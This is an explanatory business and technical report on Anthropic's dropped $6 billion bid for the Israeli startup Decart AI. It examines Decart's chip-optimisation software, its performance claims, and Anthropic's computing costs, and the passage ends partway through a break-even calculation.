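# Anthropic's abandoned $6 billion bid for Decart AI

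## The two companies and what happened

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was in talks to buy Decart AI, an Israeli startup, for about $6 billion. *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026), a Bloomberg story, cited people who asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. Bloomberg reported late on 7 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Scuttles Plans to Acquire AI Company Decart*, that Anthropic had dropped the deal after due diligence (a buyer's examination of a company's technology, accounts, contracts and staff before a purchase). Neither company has given a reason. On 23 November Amazon announced that it would buy Decart's technology and take on its founders and engineers for an undisclosed price, which Israeli media put at $7.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon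 buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026).

Decart is best known for AI models that generate or alter video live. Anthropic seems to have been interested instead in Decart's software for getting more work out of AI chips. One of Bloomberg's sources said this software could help Anthropic meet more demand with its existing machines.

Training uses data to set a model's internal numbers. Inference is running the trained model to answer users, and its cost rises with every request. Both run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so engineers often measure inference speed in tokens per second.

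### Decart's founders and staff

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in 2021 in Unit 8200, an elite technology unit of Israeli military intelligence, and registered Decart in September 2023. *Decart* (Shah, 2026), a profile for the investment firm Contrary, gives the fullest account of the founders. Leitersdorf, the chief executive, finished a doctorate in computer science at the Technion, Israel's leading technical university, by age 23. Shalev, who runs the product side, grew up in an ultra-Orthodox family in Bnei Brak, volunteered for the army at 23 and spent 13 years in Unit 8200, where he built large AI infrastructure projects.

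The third founder is Orian Leitersdorf, Dean's younger brother and Decart's chief scientist, who earned his own Technion doctorate at 22. Some outlets leave him out. NEWSru.co.il's *TheMarker* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an article in the Israeli newspaper TheMarker, reports that Decart did not disclose his name at first and that he was still serving in the army when the company began, which probably explains the omission. By Shah's count, the three founders together hold 64 percent of the shares, so the decision to sell was largely theirs.

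Decart is small for a company priced at $6 billion. It grew from 15 employees to more than 60 in the year to summer 2025, according to Ynetnews' *The Israeli AI unicorn that wants to replace Netflix, YouTube and TikTok*. A year later, CTech's *Can Decart Put Israel on the AI Map?* (2026) put the staff at the Tel Aviv offices at about 100, and Shah gives 133 for the whole company. Those figures are roughly consistent, since Decart also has offices in San Francisco and New York, but Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) refers to "hundreds of employees". On Shah's figure, $6 billion is about $45 million per employee.

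Dean Leitersdorf talked as if he meant to keep building Decart rather than sell it. In *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2025), he said he wanted a trillion-dollar company with a consumer app for a billion users. On stage in Paris in July 2026, he described live video for streamers and advertisers and said, "I really can't imagine being in any other market." Bloomberg reported on the Anthropic talks the following month.

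### Three products

Decart sells one piece of infrastructure and two families of video models that run on it.

The infrastructure is the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes AI models train and run faster on several makers' chips. Developers normally have to tune a neural network separately for each kind of chip, which can take months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026), Decart says DOS cuts this to a few weeks, so customers can move work between chips more cheaply when their needs change. Decart claims that DOS 2.0, released in May 2026, delivers over 1,600 tokens per second for AI agents, and it puts the industry average at around 200. Its announcement doesn't identify the model or chip behind the first number or give a source for the second, so the eightfold gap is hard to interpret.

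The other two products are world models, which generate or simulate a scene and how it changes. Lucy alters live video as it plays. For instance, a shopper can see a dress on her own moving image, and a streamer can turn his room into a cartoon. Lucy grew out of an earlier model, Mirage, which Decart launched in mid-2025. Version 2.5, from July 2026, edits high-definition video at 30 frames per second, and Decart says the model responds to a user's input in under 30 milliseconds.

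Oasis generates whole environments. It began in October 2024 as a free imitation of the video game Minecraft in which the model drew every frame in response to the player's keys and mouse, without a conventional game engine. It attracted a million users in about three days. Oasis 3, released in June 2026, produces simulated driving scenes for developers of autonomous vehicles, who cannot safely stage rare accidents on public roads. Shah reports that it still had serious faults in testing. A New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city, and cars passed through objects they should have hit.

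Decart's most dramatic efficiency claims are about video. The founders say they cut the cost of generating it from hundreds of dollars an hour to under 25 cents. Even if that figure is right, it does not carry over to Anthropic, whose main product is a language model. The tokens-per-second claim is more relevant to what Anthropic would have been buying.

### Funding

Shah lists five funding rounds, which add up to $456 million.

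| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $3 million | not given | not given |
| October 2024 | $21 million | just over $100 million | Sequoia Capital, Zeev Ventures |
| December 2024 | $32 million | $500 million | Benchmark |
| August 2025 | $100 million | $3.1 billion | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark, Zeev Ventures |
| May 2026 | $300 million | nearly $4 billion | Radical Ventures |

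For the round in the last row, Decart announced the amount and the investors but no valuation. The figure of almost $4 billion comes from the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Bloomberg. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) says Nvidia led the round, but Decart's announcement names Radical Ventures as the leader and lists Nvidia among the new investors, along with the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay. The announcement describes Amazon as a "strategic customer" and does not list it as an investor.

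Decart's valuation rose sixfold between December 2024 and August 2025, then by a little more than a quarter over the next nine months. Anthropic's reported $6 billion bid was about 50% above the valuation at which investors had bought shares three months earlier.

### Revenue and customers

Decart has never published a revenue figure. In May 2026 it said only that it earned "significant revenue" from licensing DOS to cloud providers and AI labs, most of which it does not name. Ynetnews' *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia* reports that the company earned millions of dollars within months of its founding, and TheMarker also reports that DOS earned money almost from the start.

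Revenue figures for 2025 conflict. According to a summary of an article in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, which the Technion republished at the time of the August round, the chip-acceleration business was bringing in "tens of millions of dollars". Shah estimates that total revenue at that time was between $1 million and $10 million. One figure may count the full value of signed contracts, some of which run for several years, and the other a single year's sales, but neither source gives enough detail to tell.

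Dean Leitersdorf told Garfinkle that Decart had spent less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised in the previous 11 months. Shah infers that customers were covering most of the running costs. That may be right, but the figure only puts an upper limit on Decart's losses. It doesn't show how much the company was earning, since a firm of 60 people can also keep its losses down by spending little.

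Decart's revenue cannot explain the price, whichever estimate is closer. Even if Decart was taking in $50 million a year, well above Shah's range, $6 billion would be 120 times its revenue. In May, Anthropic's investors had valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annualised revenue. At $6 billion, a buyer would have been paying for what Decart's software and engineers could do inside the buyer's own operations.

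Two of Decart's customers are known by name, eBay and Amazon, and Amazon is the more important. eBay has invested in Decart and uses its technology, according to Doan and colleagues. Decart tuned Lucy to run on Trainium3, which was the latest version of Amazon's accelerator when the two companies announced their collaboration in December 2025. Amazon began offering Decart's video models to its cloud customers that month. Amazon, the eventual buyer, had therefore been working with Decart's engineers well before Anthropic's bid became public. According to Shah, more than 100,000 developers had built something on Decart's models by June 2026, but that figure measures interest in the video products and is little evidence of DOS sales.

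### Anthropic in summer 2026

Anthropic had plenty of money but too few chips when it entered the talks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and that its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion. CTech's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion as IPO looms* reported that the run rate was above $65 billion by the end of July, up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025.

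At an event on 6 May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had prepared for tenfold growth but had seen something closer to eightyfold in revenue and usage (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already described, in early April, paying users facing usage limits and outages because Anthropic's servers could not keep up. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported stricter limits at peak hours. Some users suspected that Anthropic was also weakening its models to save computing power, which a spokesperson denied.

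Anthropic responded by signing for capacity wherever it could find it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* sets out the main agreements, with capacity measured by the electrical power it draws:

- SpaceX: all of the Colossus 1 data centre, over 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within a month
- Amazon: up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026
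- Google and the chip designer Broadcom: 5 gigawatts, starting to come online in 2027
- Microsoft and Nvidia: $30 billion of capacity in Microsoft's cloud
- Fluidstack, a data-centre company: a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure

The SpaceX deal brought quick relief, allowing Anthropic to lift the peak-hour limits on its coding tool for individual subscribers. The clearest evidence of a shortage therefore dates from the spring, and the worst may have passed by August. Still, Amazon and Google were due to deliver less than one of their promised ten or so gigawatts before 2027, while revenue had grown by more than a third between May and July. According to The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI*, Reuters was still describing the talks with Decart as part of a search for acquisitions that could help Anthropic handle growing demand. Software that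 increased the output of chips already running could, in principle, help sooner than an unfinished data centre.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, the same three chip families that Decart lists for DOS. One of Bloomberg's sources said Decart's team would have joined Anthropic's inference and performance organisation, which is responsible for running Claude efficiently.

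Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews such offerings (Anthropic, 2026). The main part of a registration statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. Because the submission was confidential, outsiders could not read Anthropic's accounts during the talks with Decart. They knew about its finances only from its own announcements and from figures that reached the press.

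Anthropic rarely makes large acquisitions, and Decart would have been its biggest known one. But $6 billion is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, so the company is unlikely to have withdrawn because it couldn't afford the deal.

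## How software lowers the cost of training and running a model

An accelerator's advertised peak is the number of arithmetic operations it could do in a second if its circuits were never idle. Real workloads fall well short of this. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation, and Amazon puts it at 40 to 50 percent for a well-optimised workload. Software such as DOS tries to recover some of the rest, and how much it can recover depends on why the chip was idle.

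### Why chips run below their peak

Slow delivery of data is a common reason that processors sit idle. An accelerator keeps a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, in memory chips beside the processor, which must read them before it can calculate with them. *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trainium3 can do 2.52 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 4.9 trillion bytes a second. Trainium3 could therefore do about 514 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

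A language model writing a reply to one user does only two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. An 8-bit parameter fills one byte, so the chip does two operations for each byte it reads when it could do 514, and it uses about 0.4 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Engineers reduce this problem by batching, in which the chip reads a parameter once and applies it to many users' replies. A batch of about 257 replies would in theory keep the arithmetic units busy, but the chip must also read stored data from each user's conversation, so large batches help less than this calculation suggests. The problem is smaller in training because the chip processes thousands of tokens together.

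Chips also lose time waiting for data from one another. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across several, which must exchange partial results many times for every token. If a chip calculates for 8 milliseconds and then exchanges results for 2, its arithmetic units are idle a fifth of the time.

The third cause is the way programs for these chips are built. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of a neural network, and conventional software runs a model as thousands of kernels, one after another. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, a study by Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, explains that each kernel takes time to set up and shut down, and writes its intermediate results to memory for the next kernel to read. This overhead matters little when many users share a batch, because each kernel runs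 for longer, but it dominates when a single user wants a fast answer.

They give an example using GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 trillion bytes a second from memory, and GLM-5 with 4-bit parameters has to read about 21 billion bytes per token. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the server could generate about 3,047 tokens per second for a single user. The fastest result from conventional software in their data for this family of models was 256 tokens per second. Newer chips alone will not close that gap, because although each generation of GPU has two to three times the bandwidth of the last, the delay before the first byte arrives has not shrunk.

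### How engineers recover the lost time

Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one. Suppose a network has to multiply each of 100 million numbers by a constant, add another constant, and set any negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read all the numbers from memory and write them all back, making six passes over the data, or 1.2 billion bytes at two bytes per number. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps while the number is on the chip, and writes the result once, making two passes, or 400 million bytes. At Trainium3's bandwidth, this reduces the time spent on memory traffic from about 245 microseconds to 82, although the arithmetic is the same. The fused kernel also needs only one launch instead of three.

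Some researchers have fused an entire model into one "megakernel". Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, did this for a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Its *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) reports that the megakernel used 78 percent of the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100 GPU and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. This was a favourable case. The laboratory's *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (2025) notes that the test used a batch of one and left out the complications of a production service. Gains on single operations can be smaller. The laboratory's *ThunderMLA* (2025) describes a fused kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This kernel was 20 to 35 percent faster than the one published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

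Shan and colleagues measured a larger gain from TileRT, which keeps one kernel running on the GPUs throughout a reply. On short prompts, it gave a single user 494 tokens per second, against 136 for the best conventional software using the same 8-bit numbers. But TileRT could serve only one request at a time on an eight-GPU server. In a test with longer prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both prompt and output tokens, while a conventional system serving 12 requests at once processed about 240.

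Writing such kernels by hand is slow, so engineers leave as much as they can to a compiler, a program that translates a developer's description of a network into instructions for one kind of chip. The compiler can also choose which operations to fuse, what order to run them in, and which data to keep close to the arithmetic units, but it misses some optimizations. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of an Amazon conference session where Trainium users discussed this. Joe Rowell of Poolside, a company that trains its own models, said that ordinary compiled code might get "80% of the way there". His team then rewrites parts of it in Trainium's low-level language.

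Software can reduce a chip's work by using lower-precision numbers. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, an 8-bit one takes one, and a 4-bit one takes half a byte, so each step down halves the memory traffic. GLM-5 reads 42 billion bytes per token with 8-bit parameters and 21 billion with 4-bit ones. Many chips can also do more operations per second on smaller numbers. Colin Brace of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, said at the same session that lower precision at least doubles both compute and effective bandwidth.

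Rounding can make the model worse, but Nvidia reports that an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched the 16-bit original on four benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science. Speed comparisons also depend on precision. TileRT was 3.6 times as fast as the best conventional software that used 8-bit numbers, but only 1.9 times as fast as the best that used 4-bit numbers.

Engineers reduce the time that chips spend waiting for each other by overlapping communication with computation. They split the work into pieces so that a chip can send the results of one piece while calculating the next. In the example above, hiding all 2 milliseconds of communication behind the 8 milliseconds of arithmetic would make the system 1.25 times as fast. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) shows how to do this inside a single megakernel for a 70-billion-parameter Llama running on several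 GPUs. Orian Leitersdorf, who spoke for Decart at the Amazon session, said that Trainium makes this overlap easier because the chip has separate units for communication.

Much of this work has to be redone for each make of chip. A GPU spreads its arithmetic over many small processors, each with a little memory, while Trainium has a few large cores, each with a large on-chip memory. A kernel that runs well on one may therefore be slow on the other, even after translation. Modern frameworks have made the translation easier. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) distinguishes compatibility, which determines whether familiar code will run on a new chip, from optimisation, which determines how well it runs.

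A new model can be as hard to support as a new chip. Shan and colleagues found that TileRT supported only a handful of models, because a change to the attention mechanism can invalidate much of its carefully planned schedule. They write that AI coding tools speed up the tuning of known patterns, but that new patterns still need expert judgement. This creates an opportunity for a company that can do the work faster than its customers can.

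### The arithmetic of a saving

A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token of training text: two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. This gives the number of chip-hours:

Training chip-hours = 6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. AWS lists the peak speed of Trainium2, the chip before Trainium3, as 667 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the run takes about 6.25 million chip-hours. Raising utilisation to 50 percent reduces that to 5 million. On 10,000 chips, the run would then take 21 days instead of 26, and at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, its cost would fall from $12.5 million to $10 million.

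Raising utilisation by a quarter therefore cuts the cost by a fifth. Better utilisation can cut the cost of a workload already at 40 percent by at most a factor of 2.5, since no chip can exceed 100 percent of its peak.

Improving one kernel does less than the kernel's own speed-up suggests. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when a part taking a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times as fast:

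Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If a kernel takes 30 percent of a model's running time and an engineer doubles its speed, the whole model runs 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the model only 1.43 times as fast. If attention took 30 percent of the running time, the 20 to 35 percent gain from ThunderMLA would make the whole model just 5 to 8 percent faster. A large overall gain requires work on almost every part of the system, which is one reason for a company to buy a whole stack and the team that built it.

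For inference the formula is simpler:

Cost per token = chip price per hour ÷ tokens per hour

A chip's total output depends on how fast it answers each user. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the slower setting produces 21 million tokens an hour at 19 cents per million, and the faster one produces 720,000 at $5.56 per million. Answering each user ten times as fast therefore makes each token cost about thirty times as much.

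A provider can trade speed per user for total output per chip, or the reverse, without improving its software. Better software raises one without lowering the other, so a claim about "tokens per second" is hard to judge unless it includes both numbers. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source serving program, reports up to 130,000 total tokens per second per GPU on one model and up to 376 tokens per second for a user on another. Both are legitimate measures of speed, but the first figure is about 350 times the second.

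### What Decart has disclosed about DOS

Decart has published little about how DOS works. According to its product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, DOS sits between the model and the chip and tunes the kernels, the compilers and the runtime (the software that manages the work while the model is running). In its May announcement, Decart said the compilers are its own, but Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether they are meant to replace the ones chip makers supply.

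The most informative source, Decart's January 2026 technical post *Introducing Lucy 2*, describes megakernels that reduce launch overhead and keep intermediate results close to the arithmetic units. Decart's engineers also run tiny tests on each accelerator to learn how many clock cycles its operations take, then design the model to suit the chip. These are versions of methods that Hazy Research and others have published. Decart may well carry them out better or faster than other teams, but its posts don't contain enough detail to show that.

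Decart's history gives some support to the claim that DOS cuts porting from months to weeks. Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future* reports that Decart ran entirely on Nvidia GPUs until summer 2025, when it agreed to try Trainium. Weeks later, Amazon invited Dean Leitersdorf to demonstrate the results at its December conference. But this was a single port of a video model that Decart had designed itself. Moving another company's large language model could take longer, and Decart has not published a timed example.

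Its performance figures vary a good deal in how much they specify:

| Claim | Model | Chip | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens per second | not given | not given | an "industry average" of around 200 |
| 1,500 tokens per second | gpt-oss-120b | not given | nothing |
| Up to 3 times faster responses per user | not given | Nvidia GPU, type not given | "leading systems" |
| 8 times the tokens per second | not given | TPU, version not given | an undefined baseline |
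| About 100 video frames per second | Decart's live video model | Trainium3 | 26 on an unnamed GPU |
| 30 times the video frames per second | not given | Trainium, version not given | an undefined baseline |
| Over 80 percent utilisation | Lucy 2 | Trainium3 | the chip's peak |
| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | not given | not given | not given |

### Tokens per second

The figure of 1,600 tokens per second is almost certainly the speed for one user. Decart's announcement doesn't say so, but a chart on its product page shows DOS on an Nvidia GPU with speed per user running up to 1,700 and output per chip up to 70,000. A speed of 1,600 is very fast for one user but would be unremarkable as a chip's total output, since Shan and colleagues measured 5,900 with ordinary software. The chart is meant to show that DOS improves both measures together, but its comparison line is a "market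 average" that Decart doesn't define.

The industry average of 200 tokens per second looks fair for large models. Raha and Dutt, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, reported that their service ran DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens per second, the fastest speed that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured for that model. But Decart may have compared different models. The only language model that the product page names beside a speed is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 37 billion. If the 1,600 figure also comes from gpt-oss-120b, a chip would have had roughly a seventh as many parameters to read per token, which alone could explain much of the eightfold gap.

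Through its Cogito service, Decart sells access to open language models running on DOS. Decart's *Overview* of Cogito advertised speeds 14 times those of typical providers. The baseline of about 70 tokens per second was another provider's published figure for models of the Llama 70B class, while Cogito was serving Kimi, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. On a later version of the site, Decart compares Cogito with a "typical fast tier" at 200 tokens per second and puts the advantage at about 5 times. Cogito's own speed is a little over 1,000 tokens per second in both comparisons. The site's side-by-side demonstration is a simulation.

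In the launch video for the May funding round, *Decart Raises $300M to Build the Future of Realtime AI*, the company says DOS is an order of magnitude faster than any other system. So Decart has published multiples of 3, 5, 8, 10 and 14 for what seems to be much the same ability. The lowest, against "leading systems", is probably the most useful to a buyer with good engineers of its own.

Other companies have reached similar speeds. Nvidia says that eight B200 GPUs delivered over 1,000 tokens per second per user on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters. It attributes a fourfold gain over its earlier software to 8-bit numbers, kernel fusion, faster hand-offs between kernels and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Nvidia has an interest in the result, but it names the model, the chip and the baseline.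 Independently measured gains from fusion are generally smaller: about 1.5 times for Hazy Research's small Llama and 1.9 to 3.6 times for TileRT on short prompts. A threefold gain for one user is within that range, but an eightfold gain on the same model and chip would be exceptional.

Baselines also go out of date quickly. In another post, Nvidia says that software alone cut the cost per token of DeepSeek V4 on its Blackwell chips by a factor of up to five in one month. New models tend to run on poorly tuned software at first, so a comparison made soon after release can make almost any optimiser look good.

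### Frames per second and utilisation

The evidence on video is better, although several of the published numbers probably describe the same result. Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had reached at most 26 frames per second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. On AWS's customer page, he reports up to 4 times the frame rate, twice the cost efficiency, and a drop in latency from 40 to 10 milliseconds. A system that produces frames one at a time spends about 38 milliseconds on each at 26 frames per second and about 10 at 101, so the latency figures are probably the frame rates in another form. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) repeats the claim as 4 times faster video at half the cost of GPUs.

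Generating four times as many frames at half the cost per frame implies that the Trainium system costs about twice as much per hour as the GPU system. If the hourly prices were equal, the cost per frame would fall by 75 percent instead of the claimed 50 percent.

GeekRadar points out that Decart has not identified the GPU or given enough detail about resolution, batching and picture quality for anyone to repeat the test. A more basic problem for a buyer of DOS is that the test compares two chips, and Decart presumably used its own optimisation methods on both. If so, the fourfold gain mostly reflects how well Trainium suits this model, rather than how DOS compares with ordinary software on the same chip. Orian Leitersdorf broke the gain down by chip, saying that Trainium2 was twice as fast as the best GPUs and Trainium3 twice as fast as Trainium2.

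The May announcement promises "up to" 100 frames per second in full high definition. Decart's released models Lucy 2 and Lucy 2.5 both run at 30. That is enough for ordinary live video, so the extra speed would mostly matter for uses such as games and virtual reality, or for serving more viewers per chip.

The utilisation figure is the strongest of Decart's claims. In Decart's May announcement, Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Amazon's Annapurna Labs, said that Lucy 2 exceeded 80 percent utilisation on Trainium3. Typical utilisation is 40 to 50 percent, so the gain is between 1.6 and 2 times. The claim is about a specific model and chip, and it does not depend on a competitor as a baseline. Amazon is not neutral, because it sells the chip, but it does know the hardware.

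Amazon reports that Odyssey, another startup that builds world models, also reached 80 percent on Trainium3 with little help from Amazon's engineers. Orian Leitersdorf gave the chip much of the credit for Decart's result. Its large memory let Decart keep intermediate results on the chip throughout the model, which he said was not possible on chips with small, scattered memories.

Reaching 80 percent is also easier with video than with a chatbot. A video model works on a whole frame at once, so it uses each parameter many times after reading it. A language model writing a reply produces one token at a time, so it loses most of its time to the memory problem described above. Training a language model is closer to the video case. Decart's result is therefore reasonable evidence that its engineers can get the most out of Trainium, but weaker evidence of what they could do for a service like Claude.

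### The hundredfold cost claim

In its announcement, Decart claims a more than 100-fold improvement in cost efficiency. Better use of the chip alone could hardly produce that. If utilisation starts at 40 percent, perfect software would cut costs by a factor of 2.5. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers might cut them by another factor of 4, for a total of 10. The remaining factor of 10 would have to come from a very inefficient starting point or from changes to the model.

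Both are plausible for live video. Software built for large batches can perform very badly when it has to produce each frame immediately. Decart also designs its own video models around the chip, and a smaller model, or one that needs fewer steps per frame, can save far more than a faster kernel. But the product page describes DOS as a way to run "the same model" faster. A customer that keeps its existing model could expect only part of the saving.

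Decart's published figures differ too much to show how far its software lowers costs. According to its product page, DOS brings live video generation down to $0.01 per second, or $36 an hour. The founders have elsewhere claimed less than 25 cents an hour, which is more than 144 times lower. One figure may be the price to customers and the other Decart's own computing cost, or they may refer to different models. Deutscher says DOS can cut the cost of "some neural networks" a hundredfold, which is safer to read as a claim about certain models than as a general promise.

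### Cheaper training and cheaper inference

Decart presents DOS as software for both training and inference, but nearly everything it has published concerns inference, such as tokens per second, frames per second and the cost of generating video. It has not published a comparison of the chip-hours a training run takes with and without DOS.

Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) reports that most of Decart's revenue came from a product that helps language models run efficiently after training. Contrary Research describes DOS simply as an inference-optimisation layer. Describing DOS as a way to train models more cheaply therefore leaves out its use in running trained models, the part of the business with the most evidence behind it.

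Training and inference also overlap. Rowell said that a company like Poolside spends more computing time on serving customers and on inference within the training process than on the big initial training run. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model writes many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour the better ones. Writing those attempts is inference, as is producing artificial training data or testing a new model. The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers none of this. Software that only sped up inference could therefore make a new model noticeably cheaper to develop.

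However, cheaper inference does not necessarily reduce total spending. Rowell described demand for inference as elastic, because Poolside's researchers find more uses for its models when they are cheaper to run.

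## What the software could have been worth to Anthropic

Doan and colleagues reported, citing one person familiar with the talks, that Anthropic made the bid because DOS could help its existing machines handle more demand. The software's value to Anthropic depends on how much the company spends on computing, how much of that work DOS could speed up, and how much DOS would improve on what Anthropic's engineers had already achieved. Anthropic has since published its computing bill, but its accounts give only a rough guide to how much of the work DOS could speed up. The size of the improvement matters most, and nobody outside the two companies knows it.

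### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, seven weeks after news broke that it had dropped the deal. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose to $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of that, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the third-quarter figure at $9.86 billion.

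At an annual rate, the bill therefore rose from about $22 billion in spring to $39 billion in summer. Anthropic's negotiators would have known the spring figure in August and could probably predict the summer one. Sacra also reports that Anthropic is contractually required to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, although some of those payments may count as expenses in later years.

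Press accounts give different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they include different things. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment finally gave a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half of that falls due after 2030, which is too late to matter much here, because software that is ahead of the field today may not be ahead in three years.

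How Anthropic's computing bill divides between training and inference is less clear. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half, or 27 percent of the $8.95 billion bill. That leaves about $6.5 billion, most of which presumably went on training and research. The same article gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development, but that is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

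The research group Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimated 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which would make inference 40 percent of the total. The share may have fallen since, or the two methods may count different things.

If DOS sped up only replies to customers, it would affect about 27 percent of the bill. But much research computing, including much of reinforcement learning, is also inference. For DOS to affect half the bill, it would also have to speed up about a third of the remaining work. That seems plausible, so the calculations below mostly assume one half.

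### The chips behind the bill

Forlini reports that Anthropic uses AMD GPUs as well as Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Decart does not list AMD's chips among those that DOS supports. Anthropic's engineers have built a "proprietary orchestration layer", a program that decides which work goes to which chips in which company's cloud. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment.

Anthropic's supply contracts give some idea of its mix of chips. It has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, for capacity that InterCapital, an investment firm, says is Trainium2 and Trainium3. It is due to pay Google Cloud about $121.3 billion. Broadcom will separately supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031, InterCapital reports. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Nvidia GPUs until May 2029, though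 either side can leave on 90 days' notice. By October, further deals had raised the total it could pay SpaceX to $120.5 billion.

At the full monthly rate, the May contract with SpaceX would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill. Nvidia GPUs were therefore probably a large share of the chips Anthropic was using while it considered Decart. This weakens the case for DOS a little. Decart's best evidence is its utilisation figure on Trainium, and software for GPUs probably has less room for improvement because Nvidia and many outside programmers have spent years tuning it.

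### The break-even calculation

A simple formula gives the yearly saving:

Yearly saving = computing spend × share of work improved × (1 − 1 ÷ gain)

A gain of 1.1 means that each chip does 10 percent more work per hour, so the same work takes about 9 percent fewer chip-hours (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91). The relevant gain is the improvement over Anthropic's own software. Decart's comparisons with an "industry average" don't show that gain, because Anthropic may already be well above the average.

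If spending is $30 billion a year and the software improves half the work, a gain of 1.1 saves $30 billion × 0.5 × 0.091, or about $1.4 billion a year, and a gain of 1.3 saves about $3.5 billion. The next table repeats the calculation with Anthropic's actual spending.

| Yearly computing spend | Share improved | Gain of 1.05 | Gain of 1.1 | Gain of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22.4 billion (second-quarter rate) | one half | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
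| $39.5 billion (third-quarter rate) | one half | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $39.5 billion (third-quarter rate) | 27 percent | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

How long Anthropic would have kept the advantage matters as much as its size. Turning the formula around gives the gain at which the savings equal the price:

Gain needed = 1 ÷ (1 − price ÷ (yearly spend × share × years))

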